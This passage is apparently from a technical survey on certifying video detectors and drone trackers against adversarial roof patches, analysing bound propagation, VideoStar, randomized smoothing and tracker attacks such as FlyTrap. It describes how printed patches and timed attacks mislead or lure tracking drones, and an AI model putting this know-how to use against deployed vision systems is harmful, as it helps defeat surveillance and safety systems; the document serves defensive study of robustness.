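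If the search fails in one key frame, the mistake carries over to the next nine frames. Failures in three consecutive key frames therefore leave the vehicle unprotected for 30 frames, which is long enough for the tracker to delete its track.

PatchZero lacks a proof that its network marks every pixel of every possible patch. On the aerial and satellite pictures, the network marked 98.8% of patch pixels when the attacker knew the defense. That is excellent for a segmentation network, but at that rate the attacker would still control about 49 pixels of the drone's 64-by-64-pixel patch. Xu and colleagues observed that unmarked pixels, especially at the patch border, affect accuracy, so they widen the mask by a few pixels to cover them. They also show an example in which the network missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

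Checks on consistency between frames, like those in the 2024 defense for self-driving cars, have a different weakness. If the drone's detector finds the vehicle for two seconds and then loses it on an open road, the inconsistency is good evidence that something is wrong. But if the patch is on the roof from the start, it may hide the vehicle in all 300 frames, so the check would have no inconsistency to detect.

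A proof would require each comparison to include at least one frame whose result the attacker can't change, and a frame-wise certificate can provide that frame. Suppose the live test from ObjectSeeker's proof succeeds in frame 1, which means the vehicle detected there is real, and the detector finds nothing in frames 2 to 10. The system can then raise an alarm because a real vehicle has disappeared from its detections. It still can't distinguish a vehicle hidden by a patch from one hidden by a bridge, and it can raise such alarms only as often as frames pass the test.

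## Proving a property of a whole clip

The proofs so far concern detectors that process each frame separately. Other networks take in many frames at once and return one answer for all of them, such as the name of the action in a clip. The common design is the 3D convolutional network, which slides a block of weights across width, height and time, so each neuron in its first layer combines pixels from several neighboring frames. Such a network doesn't give a separate answer for each frame, so the proof has to cover the whole clip.

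The proof starts from a clip x with the correct label y and a set T(x) of attacked clips. It must show that the score for y stays above every other score on every clip in T(x). The margin is the score for y minus the highest other score, so the smallest margin over T(x) must be positive. T(x) contains too many clips to test one by one, so researchers compute bounds that hold for all of them.

### Limits for every neuron

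The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers. Let c be the midpoints of the limits in one layer and r the distances from the midpoints to the limits. After a layer with weights W and offsets b, the new values are

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Many layers end with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0, and the method applies it to both limits. If the lower limit on the margin is still positive at the output, the clip is certified.

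As an example, a made-up network reads two frames of one pixel each. The pixels are 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker can change each by up to ε = 0.1. Neuron a applies ReLU to the first pixel minus the second, neuron b applies ReLU to their sum, and the margin is b − 3.5a. On the clean clip, a is 0.1 and b is 1.1, so the margin is 0.75.

1. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.6.
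2. So a lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and b between 0.9 and 1.3.
3. ReLU raises the lower limit of a to 0 and leaves b unchanged.
4. The margin is at least 0.9 − 3.5 × 0.3 = −0.15.

The certificate fails because the computed worst-case margin, −0.15, is negative, yet no attack exists. Neuron a reaches 0.3 only if the first pixel rises and the second falls, and b is then 1.1, which leaves a margin of 0.05. The method combined the worst a with the worst b, although they can't occur together. It is sound because its limits are never too narrow, but in a large network the excess width builds up from layer to layer until the limits are too wide to certify anything.

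The same method can cover a patch with arbitrary content. For a single image and one patch position, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) gives every pixel inside the patch the limits 0 and 1 and leaves the others at their exact values. Checking every position takes one pass through the network per position. To keep the limits narrow enough, the paper includes them in training, using either a random sample of positions or positions selected by a helper network. In the two-frame example, the lowest possible margin falls to −3.5 when both pixels have limits of 0 and 1.

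### A change that all frames share

Varghese and colleagues observe that a sticker on a bumper does not change independently in every frame. Based on this, their method, Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), describes the attacker's change with three kinds of rule. Some pixel values may change by up to a limit ε, some may not change, and some pairs of values must change by the same amount. If the pairs link the same pixel across all frames, the result is the small shared change of model E.

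The rule about pairs makes the limits for the first layer narrower. If several pixels share one change δ, their joint effect on a neuron is δ times the sum of their weights. The neuron's value therefore stays within

z ± Σ_r ε_r |α_r|

where z is its value on the clean clip, r runs over the separate changes under the attacker's control, ε_r is the limit on change r, and α_r is the sum of the weights on all pixels that share it. Interval bounds remove the minus signs before adding the weights, so weights of opposite sign can't cancel. The STBP limits add first. They are also exact, because an attacker can reach them by setting each change to +ε_r or −ε_r to match the sign of α_r.

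In the two-frame example, a has the weights +1 and −1. If the frames change independently, a can move by 2ε = 0.2 in either direction. If both frames change by the same amount, the changes cancel because the weights sum to 0, and a stays at 0.1. Neuron b can still fall to 0.9, so the margin is at least 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the clip is certified.

After the first layer, STBP continues with either ordinary interval bounds or a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a change. With the Lipschitz constant, the output stays within L√d·ρ of its value at the midpoint of the first-layer bounds, where d is the number of first-layer neurons and ρ is the largest distance from any neuron's midpoint to its bound. With 100,000 neurons, √d is about 316, so the Lipschitz option works only for networks with a very small L. Varghese and colleagues say it suits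 networks optimized for Lipschitz continuity.

On a trained network, the gain from sharing is much smaller than in the example. Varghese and colleagues tested the sharing rule on a model that classifies clips of handwritten digits. On average, it made the limits about 1.20 times narrower in the first layer and 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower in the later ones. Weights for neighboring frames evidently cancel very little. Since the widths grow roughly in proportion to ε, the same proof should work for an ε about 20% larger.

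### When the patch moves by one pixel

The cancellation also depends on the change staying on the same pixel. Suppose the patch moves one pixel to the right between the two frames. In frame 1 the watched pixel shows the patch's second column, and in frame 2 it shows the first. Those columns can change by different amounts, δ₂ and δ₁, so a shifts by δ₂ − δ₁, which can be as large as 2ε. The lower limit on the margin drops back to −0.15, and the certificate fails.

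STBP's theorem would allow this movement, since its pairs can link any two pixels. A rule could tie pixel 10 in frame 1 to pixel 11 in frame 2, and the weights of a neuron that follows the vehicle would then cancel. However, the shortcut Varghese and colleagues describe sums each weight's values over time at a fixed position, so it assumes the change doesn't move. Real movement also rarely comes in whole pixels. If the drone's 640-pixel frame were shrunk to 32 pixels, the vehicle would move 0.2 pixels per frame, and its patch would be about three pixels wide. Pixels at the patch's edge would mix paint and roof in proportions that change from frame to frame.

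A print also replaces the roof's color instead of adding to it, so the change it makes depends on how bright the roof was in each frame. The exact calculation can be adapted to this, although Varghese and colleagues do not do so. If the print has an unknown color p between 0 and 1 that appears in both frames of the example, neuron a is p − p = 0, neuron b is 2p, and the margin can't fall below 0. That is just short of a certificate but much better than the −3.5 that the limits of 0 and 1 gave without sharing. Using this calculation for the drone would require an exact map from the print to the pixels of every frame, including the effect of the light. Counting by placement needs a similar map, but only for the patch's outline.

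### Tests on clips of 32 by 32 pixels

Varghese and colleagues tested small networks on clips of digits, videos of human actions, road scenes for choosing a steering direction, and 3D medical scans. For the videos and road scenes, they built a benchmark called ST-Bench. The YOLOv12 detector draws boxes around the objects in each frame, and a file records how every object moves. The attacker may change only pixels inside the boxes. The boxes follow their objects, but the paper does not explain how the same change applies to two boxes in different places.

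The action videos come from UCF-101, which has 101 classes. A network with two convolutional layers, trained on 30 frames per clip at 256 by 342 pixels, classified only 50.8% of clips correctly. The researchers therefore shrank the frames to 32 by 32 pixels and kept five classes, which raised accuracy to 74.41%. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of clips that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies. CROWN-IBP is an established method that combines interval bounds with a second, backward pass from the output. The STBP columns use the Lipschitz constant.

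| ε | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | STBP, changes anywhere | STBP, changes inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 2.07 | 18.36 | 19.36 |
| 0.0001 | 20.03 | 49.93 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| 0.00001 | 26.36 | 63.48 | 67.3 | 71.81 |

The main text of the paper compares CROWN-IBP only with the last column. The appendix adds the column for changes anywhere in the frame, and its headings suggest that CROWN-IBP also had to cover such changes. If so, CROWN-IBP is slightly ahead at ε = 0.0001 when both methods cover changes anywhere, and STBP's 12-point lead in the last column comes from letting the attacker change fewer pixels.

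The good results are for very small changes. Stored video usually has 256 brightness levels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step between levels is 0.0039. The three smallest values of ε are below one step, though shrinking a frame averages its pixels and can produce finer differences. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half steps, the best method certifies one clip in eight.

A network that always gave the same answer would be immune to every attack, and with five equally common classes its certified accuracy would be 20% at any ε. STBP exceeds that only in the last two rows. This also casts doubt on the driving and medical results. With changes inside boxes, the steering network has a certified accuracy of 84.24% at every ε from 0.01 down, the same as its accuracy without an attack. The smaller medical network likewise stays at 72.88%. Either every correct answer is that stable, or these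 networks give nearly every input the most common answer. The paper's dataset descriptions don't include how common each class is, so readers can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### Claims that the tables contradict

Varghese and colleagues write that STBP reaches "over 85% robust accuracy" for driving and medical imaging under patch changes. That is higher than the ordinary accuracy in their tables, which is about 84.2% for driving and at most 73.0% for the scans, and certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. They also report an improvement from 49.32% to 77.05% on the digit clips at ε = 0.0001, but the tables show 53.2% rising to 92% for the smaller digit network and 69.1% rising to 91.2% for the other. Their claimed gain of "up to 1.7 times" over interval bounds matches the smaller digit network, but the ratio on UCF-101 at the same ε is 3.1.

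The UCF-101 percentages also don't fit the listed sample size. The paper lists 500 samples for that test, so each percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but 74.41%, 61.9% and 71.81% are not. For driving, 84.24% matches 946 of the 1,123 samples listed, but 7.24%, the figure for changes inside boxes at ε = 0.1, matches no whole number of samples. The mistakes may be harmless slips in writing up the work, but exact certified percentages should correspond to exact counts.

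Shared changes are a subset of independent ones, so certifying against them is easier. Varghese and colleagues rely on this subset relation when they say that sharing reduces the attacker's freedom and may make attacks weaker, and when they prove that the first-layer limits are tighter. Yet they attribute their small values of ε to certifying against a richer threat. The small values must instead come from loose limits in the later layers, from networks that small changes really can fool, or from both.

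### VideoStar

VideoStar, the method of *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025), keeps the relationships between neurons that interval bounds discard. It is now part of NNV, a verification tool developed mainly at Vanderbilt University, under the name VolumeStar. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as a kind of star set, which contains every clip

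x = c + Σ α_i v_i with Pα ≤ q

Here c is the clean clip, and each v_i is a clip that describes one direction of change. Each α_i is how far the attacker moves in direction v_i, and the matrix P and vector q set linear limits on the α_i.

The two-frame example becomes (0.6, 0.5) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, 1), with both α₁ and α₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. After the first layer, a = 0.1 + α₁ − α₂ and b = 1.1 + α₁ + α₂. Because both expressions contain the same α₁ and α₂, the calculation rules out a being highest when b is lowest. The lowest calculated margin is 0.05, so the clip is certified even when the frames change independently. A change shared by both frames can also be represented, using the single direction (1, 1).

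ReLU makes this computationally demanding. Neuron a could be negative or positive, so an exact calculation splits into two cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of such neurons. The approximate versions avoid the split by enclosing ReLU's output in a slightly larger set. According to Varghese and colleagues, they still have to solve two optimization problems for every neuron in every layer to find its limits.

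The newest results are from Tumlin and colleagues, who tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, allowing changes of 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255 in every pixel. It certified seven of the ten at each setting, in 35 to 38 seconds per clip on average, and its limits were too loose to decide the other three. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility and say that the number and size of the frames restrict the method. Every v_i is a whole clip, so a longer clip needs more directions, and each one is larger.

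Varghese and colleagues compare STBP with VideoStar on 16-frame clips, which they made by repeating a photograph of a traffic sign with slight movement. The VideoStar figures come from the original paper.

| ε | VideoStar, certified | VideoStar, time per clip | STBP with sampling, "verified" | STBP with sampling, time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.16% | 222 s | 99.98% | 0.10 s |
| 2/255 | 74.88% | 460 s | 93.1% | 0.13 s |
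| 3/255 | 57.21% | 1,044 s | 91.2% | 0.17 s |

The table compares proofs with estimates from STBP, which appears to be thousands of times faster and more accurate. The version of STBP used here encloses the first layer's possible values in an ellipsoid, runs the rest of the network on random points on the ellipsoid's surface (75 per clip in the digit tests), and takes the lowest and highest outputs as the limits. An attack that lies between the points goes unnoticed. Varghese and colleagues say that this version is "not strictly sound" and that its figures are estimates, but their abstract omits this qualification when it claims stronger guarantees than existing methods. They add that the two sound versions would take about the same time or less, but give no certified percentages for them on this test.

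Checking more points on the ellipsoid's surface would not fix the problem, because a network's highest and lowest outputs can occur inside the ellipsoid. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|. For z between −1 and 1, both end points give 1, but the lowest output is 0, at z = 0. The paper's theorem states that the limits are sound if the points cover the whole surface, but this relies on the false premise that the highest and lowest outputs always occur there. The appendix also describes a finite sample as a conservative estimate that tightens as points are added, but adding points can only widen the sampled range.

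The comparison has two more problems. The networks differ, since Varghese and colleagues' model was right on 71.23% of clips and VideoStar's on 87.5%. And a score of 99.98% is impossible with 215 test clips, because one failure lowers it to 99.53%. Only the running times are reliable. VideoStar needed almost four minutes per clip at the smallest ε and 17 minutes at the largest.

### Other proofs about video

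According to Tumlin and colleagues, only one line of work had formally verified video classifiers before VideoStar. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska study a network that extracts features from each frame and combines them with a second network that retains information from earlier frames. The attacker changes the optical flow, which is the estimated motion of pixels from one frame to the next. They aim to find the maximum safe radius, the distance from the clip's own flow to the nearest flow that changes the label.

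Wu and Kwiatkowska assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which lets them replace the infinite set of flows with a finite grid and a proven limit on the error. They search the grid as a cooperative game in which one player picks a flow and the other picks which parts of it to change. A gradient-guided search lowers the upper bound on the radius, another search raises the lower bound, and both bounds are valid whenever the process stops. The method suits attacks that distort movement, but a roof patch travels with the vehicle, so it can replace the picture and leave the flow almost unchanged.

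*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025) tests whether networks are robust to geometric changes, such as rotating the picture. A few numbers describe such a change, so the researchers can search directly for the worst one instead of passing bounds through the layers. This makes the method feasible for large networks, and they report the first such validation of large 3D networks for video. The method is provably sound only under conditions set out in the paper. Outside them, it relies on heuristics, and the researchers found no wrong verdicts on a large set of benchmarks. Geometric changes matter for a drone circling its target, but a proof about them does not cover changes to the vehicle's paint.

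The test closest to the drone's detector used still images. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3 to check three properties of TinyYOLO, a small object detector, under changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and confirmed each in 111 to 132 seconds. The result is statistical. NNV3 computes a set of outputs from 9,230 sampled inputs, and with at least 99.9% confidence, a new input drawn the same way has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in that set. An attacker does not choose inputs at random, however, and the guarantee could hold even if one input in a trillion were harmful.

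### A label for the clip or a box in every frame

The sound video proofs by Varghese, Tumlin and their colleagues show that a clip's label stays the same under small, bounded changes to its pixels. That is not enough for the drone's operator, because the patch on her vehicle's roof can change pixels by half the brightness range or more, and a tracker needs a box around the vehicle in each frame. With a correct label for ten seconds of video, she would know that a vehicle was there but not where it was.

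Bound propagation could in principle certify boxes as well, and the result would be stronger than ObjectSeeker's, which includes no IoU guarantee for a patch on the object. A detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence and four coordinates, and bound propagation would give limits for all of these numbers. Suppose the limits keep one candidate's confidence above the threshold and each of its edges within 5 pixels of the vehicle's true box, which measures 160 by 80 pixels. The smallest possible box then measures 150 by 70 pixels, so the IoU with the true box is at least 0.82. The proof would also have to limit the other candidates, because the detector keeps only the most confident of a set of overlapping boxes, and a patch could raise the confidence of a badly placed one.

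No published result comes close to this for a patch of arbitrary content in video. The drone's ten-second clip has about 369 million pixel values, 4,000 times as many as each UCF-101 clip, and the limits would have to stay narrow while thousands of those values in every frame could take any level. Shrinking the frames to 32 by 32 pixels would reduce the vehicle to 8 by 4 pixels. Many recent detectors and trackers also depend on attention, the mechanism that lets a network weigh any part of its input against any other. NNV3 does not yet handle attention, and Varghese and colleagues report that the closed-form limits needed to do so are still missing.

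## Guarantees for models that remember earlier frames

ObjectSeeker's per-frame certificates can be combined over a clip only because it processes each frame independently. Many video models instead keep a buffer of recent frames or a stored image of the target. Their output for frame 50 depends on earlier frames that the attacker has also changed, so a proof that assumes those frames are clean can fail.

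Suppose a model averages the detector's confidence over the current frame and the two before it, and reports a vehicle if the average is at least 0.5. The clean confidence is 0.8 in every frame. If a patch lowers the current frame's confidence to 0, the average is still 0.53 and the model still reports the vehicle. A certificate that covers a patch in only one frame at a time would hold for the entire clip. But the patch is on the roof in all three frames, so it can lower the average to 0.

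Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, treat streams separately partly because an attacker can watch a stream and wait for a critical moment, such as a car's approach to a stop sign. Earlier proofs for systems whose decisions depend on the whole history weaken as the stream gets longer, until they guarantee nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore ask what can be proved if the model uses only a fixed number of recent inputs.

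### Random noise and a majority vote

Their method builds on randomized smoothing, a technique for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee with Gaussian noise. It turns any image classifier into a certified one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
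2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the commonest label.

The proof measures an attack by its norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the commonest label, and p_B an upper limit for any other label. No attack with a norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is about 1.16.

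The proof relies on the fact that an attack shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. With two labels, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For this classifier, a shift of norm d lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

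This argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it works for networks far too large for bound propagation. However, accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise needed for the largest radius reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%, compared with 67% at the smallest. The probabilities come from sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

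### A limit on average performance

Kumar and colleagues apply the noise to a stream of t inputs. The model's answer at each step may depend on at most the last w inputs, and a score between 0 and 1 measures how good that answer is. The attacker may change every input, but the average change can't exceed a budget:

(1/t) · Σ d(x_i, x′_i) ≤ ε

where d is the norm of the change to input i. The model adds noise to each input once and makes one prediction, so it needs no more computation than an ordinary model. Conventional smoothing may need about a million noisy copies for each answer. The theorem states that the attack lowers the average expected score by at most

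w · ψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·σ))

where erf is the error function, and ψ(ε) is the largest difference that a shift of norm ε can make to the probability of any event under the noise.

The proof replaces the clean inputs in a window with attacked ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by at most ψ applied to the size of that input's change, so the total change is at most the sum of these bounds over the window. Each input appears in at most w windows, which gives the factor w. Because ψ flattens as its argument grows, spreading the budget evenly gives the largest sum. The same bound holds against a stronger attacker who can alter an input again each time it appears in a new window.

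Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. For Gaussian noise, one can get a better bound by treating the whole window as a single input, which they do not do. The norm of the window's total change is at most the sum of the norms of the changes to its w parts, so the average loss is at most ψ(wε). The table shows both limits, in percentage points, for a budget of one tenth of the noise level (ε = 0.1σ).

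| Inputs the model uses | Published limit on the loss | Limit for the window as one input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 39.9 | 38.3 |
| 16 | 63.8 | 57.6 |
| 30 | no guarantee | 86.6 |

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on spoken digits and on motion-sensor readings from people walking, sitting or lying down, but not on video. The main tests used w = 2. Each speech input had 4,000 values, and the noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. At the highest noise level, the theorem guarantees that an average change of norm 0.4 lowers performance by at most 39.5 points. Spread evenly over 4,000 values, that change is about 0.006 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their plots, shorter windows gave stronger certificates, and the smoothed models always did better under attack than the certified minimum.

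The theorem's main weakness for tracking is that it bounds an average. A guarantee that 90% of the drone's 300 answers are right still allows 30 wrong ones in a row, which is enough to lose the track. The attack budget is also an average, so an attacker could leave 270 frames alone and change the other 30 by ten times that average.

If the threat model limits the change to every frame, the proof's intermediate step limits the loss in expected score at each output. The expectation is over the noise, so a model with a 95% chance of a correct answer still fails in one frame in twenty on average. Certifying individual answers would require a majority vote over many noisy copies of each window, which brings back the computation the method was designed to avoid.

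### Smoothing a whole video

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to video. Its network, a 3D ResNeXt-101, classifies actions in UCF-101 clips by splitting each video into chunks of 8 or 16 frames and averaging its predictions over them. Smooth-Reduce adds noise to copies of overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames and combines the predictions across sub-videos by taking their mean or maximum. It then counts the winning labels over the noisy copies and computes a certified radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

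Without noise, the network classified about 86% of the test videos correctly. Joshi and colleagues tested noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report that both versions certified more videos than standard smoothing did. They plot the video results but don't tabulate them, and they describe the radii as "still somewhat low". Adding noise often caused what they call catastrophic losses of accuracy, and memory limits kept them to 1,000 noisy copies per video, compared with 100,000 for images. With 1,000 copies and their stated failure probability of 0.001%, the formula can't give a radius above about 2.3σ, even if every copy gets the right label. The certified radius, which limits the total change across all frames of the video, is therefore at most about 2.3 at the highest noise level.

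Even that may overstate the guarantee, because the theorem covers noise added once to the whole input, while the published algorithm draws separate noise for each sub-video. A frame that appears in ten sub-videos gets ten independent noisy versions, which together reveal more of the attacker's change than one would. Dividing the radius by the square root of the largest number of sub-videos that share a frame (about 3.2 for ten sub-videos) would be the safer choice. The paper does not discuss this, and Joshi and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their method.

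### How large a patch is on this scale

A patch changes few pixels by a large amount, so its norm is much larger than these radii. The drone's 64-pixel patch has 12,288 color values. If a black-and-white print changes each by 0.5, the norm is 0.5 × √12,288, or about 55 in a single frame and 960 over the clip. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3.0. A change of that norm, spread evenly over the patch in one frame, would alter each value by only 0.027, or about 7 of 256 brightness levels.

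More noise would not solve the problem. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, the radius at a 0.1% failure probability is only about 3.8σ. A radius of 55 would need σ of at least 14, which is 14 times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images, but a sharper camera would not help here. Doubling the resolution roughly doubles the noise that a classifier can tolerate, but it also doubles the norm of the patch.

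Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere certifies robustness within a ball, meaning to all changes whose norm is below a given bound. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other noise to certify sets of changes with other shapes. For a patch, the natural choice would be overwhelming noise inside the patch area and none outside it. This would destroy all the information in that area, which a mask does with less computation.

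### Trackers that carry a picture forward

A tracker that follows one marked target has a longer memory than any sliding-window model, because the image it stores from frame 1 affects every later prediction.

The sliding-window theorem does not help here, because frame 1 belongs to every window. An attacker could use the whole budget of 300ε on that frame. At ε = 0.1σ, the change to the stored picture then has a norm of 30σ and ψ is practically 1, so none of the 300 answers has a guarantee. If the operator marked the vehicle before it had a patch, the stored picture is clean and this attack is not possible.

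An early frame can also affect later ones through the search area, even if the tracker never changes its stored picture. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* that trackers look for the target only around its estimated position. This makes some attacks harder, since a patch elsewhere in the frame is out of view. But if a patch inside the search area moves the box onto the car behind, the next search starts there, and each later search starts from the result of the one before, so the effect can last for the whole clip.

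Other trackers, which Jia and colleagues call online, keep learning from the frames they process. Suppose a tracker replaces 1% of its stored picture with the latest view of the target in every frame. If a patch is visible for 30 frames, 26% of the stored picture comes from patched frames. After 100 further clean frames, the share is still 9.5%. The patch's influence never reaches zero, and it fades only if the tracker's box is on the vehicle. If the box has drifted onto the road, the tracker stores pictures of road, and the error grows without any further action by the attacker. If the patch stays on the roof throughout, every update contains the attacker's pixels.

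### What attacks on these trackers achieve

*Cross-Modal Stealth* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind ObjectSeeker, attacks trackers that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, as military drones often carry. Such trackers might be harder to fool, because a printed pattern need not affect the thermal picture. The team optimized a colored patch for the ordinary camera and a dark shape for the thermal one, and pasted both onto the center of the target from the second frame onward.

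The table gives the precision rate, the share of frames in which the center of the tracker's box is close enough to the true center. The patches were trained on RGBT234 and tested on new footage from LasHeR.

| Tracker | Keeps learning | RGBT234, no patch | RGBT234, random noise patch | RGBT234, optimized patch | LasHeR, no patch | LasHeR, optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViPT | no | 0.835 | 0.787 | 0.578 | 0.651 | 0.310 |
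| BAT | no | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.609 | 0.702 | 0.371 |
| APFNet | yes | 0.827 | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.391 |
| MANet | yes | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.349 | 0.455 | 0.389 |

ViPT and BAT still lost about 0.26 on RGBT234 with a clean first frame, so a clean stored picture doesn't protect a tracker by itself. Learning during tracking had no consistent effect. APFNet and MANet both do it, but on RGBT234 APFNet lost the least of the four trackers and MANet the most. On LasHeR, both lost much less than ViPT and BAT, but they also started from lower scores.

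APFNet did better with a patch of random noise than with no patch. The paper suggests that the noise gives a learning tracker a steady landmark, and a pattern that stays on the roof might well make a vehicle easier to recognize. But the same noise lowered MANet's precision on RGBT234 by 0.080, so the effect isn't reliable.

In a physical test, real objects carried a printed patch and a shape cut from aluminum foil, which reflects an object's heat back. ViPT's precision fell from 0.998 to 0.709.

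*FlyTrap* demonstrates a failure that precision rates can miss. Its attacker carries an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker's box too small. The drone keeps its distance by holding the box at its original size, so when the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. If the pattern always halves the box's width, a drone that starts at 20 meters will settle at about 10. In tests on a drone the researchers built, with full knowledge of its model, the attack always brought the drone close enough for capture, sensor attacks or a crash. It also worked on three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir. A certificate that only keeps the box on the target would not prevent this, because the tracker may follow the right person throughout.

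The attack also undermines any certificate computed on recorded footage. On a recording, the attacker changes pixels but not the camera's path. In flight, a smaller box in frame 50 changes where the drone is in frame 51, so the clean parts of the picture change too. A proof about the clean clip then covers frames that the camera never records. Live certificates avoid this problem because they use the frame the camera took.

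### Defenses, none of them certified

Jia and colleagues built a defense by reversing their own attack. The attack adds small changes to every frame, starting its search for each frame's changes from those it found for the previous frame. The defense estimates the unknown change in each frame and removes it. They tested it on five trackers and report that it restores performance "to some extent" and slightly improves tracking when there is no attack. Because it addresses faint changes across the picture, these results provide little evidence of how it would perform against a printed patch.

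Another approach is to check whether movement is plausible. *Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026), a study of a robot that works under a microscope, compared SiamRPN, a tracker that uses a stored picture, with a Kalman filter that gives less weight to implausible measurements. SiamRPN placed 99.2% of points correctly on clean video and 88.8% under attack, while the filter placed 94.2% correctly under attack. A simpler Kalman tracker, which was poor at rejecting bad measurements, reached only 78.4%. But an attacker can aim for plausible movement. *FlyTrap* constrains its pattern to keep the box's changes consistent over time, and reports that it gets past current consistency checks.

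Two more recent defenses for video classifiers clean the clip before it reaches the network. *VideoPure* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. *FMVP* (2026) covers parts of the video with noise and reconstructs them, and its tests suggest that the cleaning still works against attacks designed for a different classifier. Both papers measure accuracy under attack, but neither proves a bound.

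A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no certified defense for trackers that store a picture, so the rest of this section is unsourced reasoning.

### Clearing the memory

If a tracker discards its memory every s frames, each answer depends on at most s frames, and the sliding-window theorem applies again. With s = 10 and ε = 0.1σ, the published limit on the average loss is 40 points. But the tracker needs a new picture of the target at every reset. If it cuts that picture from its own latest box, the new memory still depends on the frames before the reset.

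The box has to come from somewhere else. *UncTrack* (2025), which presents a tracker with a more elaborate memory, describes VOT, a standard benchmark whose scoring relies on resets. Benchmarks can restart a tracker from hand-drawn boxes. On the drone, the operator could redraw the box every second, which would take all her attention, or ObjectSeeker could supply it. With ObjectSeeker, resetting every 30 frames would take ten masked frames and 1,210 detector runs, or about 12 seconds on one processor for the ten-second clip.

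ObjectSeeker's box is a weak basis for the new stored picture, though. For a patch on the roof, its certificate guarantees only that the box touches the vehicle, so the picture could be mostly road. Even a perfect box would include the patch in the picture. If resets come at fixed intervals, an attacker with a screen can concentrate on fooling the reset in every thirtieth frame. Random intervals would prevent that timing, but the proof would have to use the longest possible interval. A reset while the vehicle is under a tree could also leave the tracker with a picture of branches.

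A strong proof is possible for models with a short memory. ObjectSeeker's argument treats the detector as a black box, so it also holds for a detector that reads several frames, provided that the same mask hides the patch in all of them. The patch may contain anything. If the model reads five frames, the drone's vehicle moves 16 pixels in that time, and the mask has to hide the patch at both ends of the movement. This leaves 22 columns of the vehicle visible in the oldest frame and 38 in the newest, compared with 43 for a single frame. Over 30 frames, the vehicle moves 116 pixels, and such a mask hides the whole vehicle until frame 22. Masks that move with the vehicle would avoid this loss, but they need a reliable estimate of its motion.

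The most drastic option is a memory that never changes. The tracker would keep the operator's first picture and search the whole frame every time. If that picture is clean, the attacker can affect each answer only through the current frame, so ObjectSeeker's masks could certify the tracker as they do a detector. The tracker would need a score threshold, because without one it would return its best match even when a mask hides the vehicle. The masks would add computing time, and the tracker would make more mistakes when other vehicles look similar. The first picture would also go out of date as the drone descends or the vehicle turns.

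## From certified detections to a certified track

ObjectSeeker's certified frames maintain the drone's track of the vehicle only if the tracker matches each guaranteed box to the right track. At the default setting (T = 0), that box might overlap the vehicle only slightly.

With a patch in the middle of the roof, ObjectSeeker may return two boxes, one around the vehicle's last 43 columns and one around its first 33. Suppose the tracker rejects matches with an IoU below 0.3. If it predicts a box 160 columns long, the fragments' IoUs with that box are 0.27 and 0.21, so neither matches. The certificate still holds, but the tracker records a miss and opens two provisional tracks. With a limit of 0.25, the larger fragment would match, but its center is 58.5 pixels from the vehicle's, so the match would introduce error into the track.

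### How the motion filter carries an error forward

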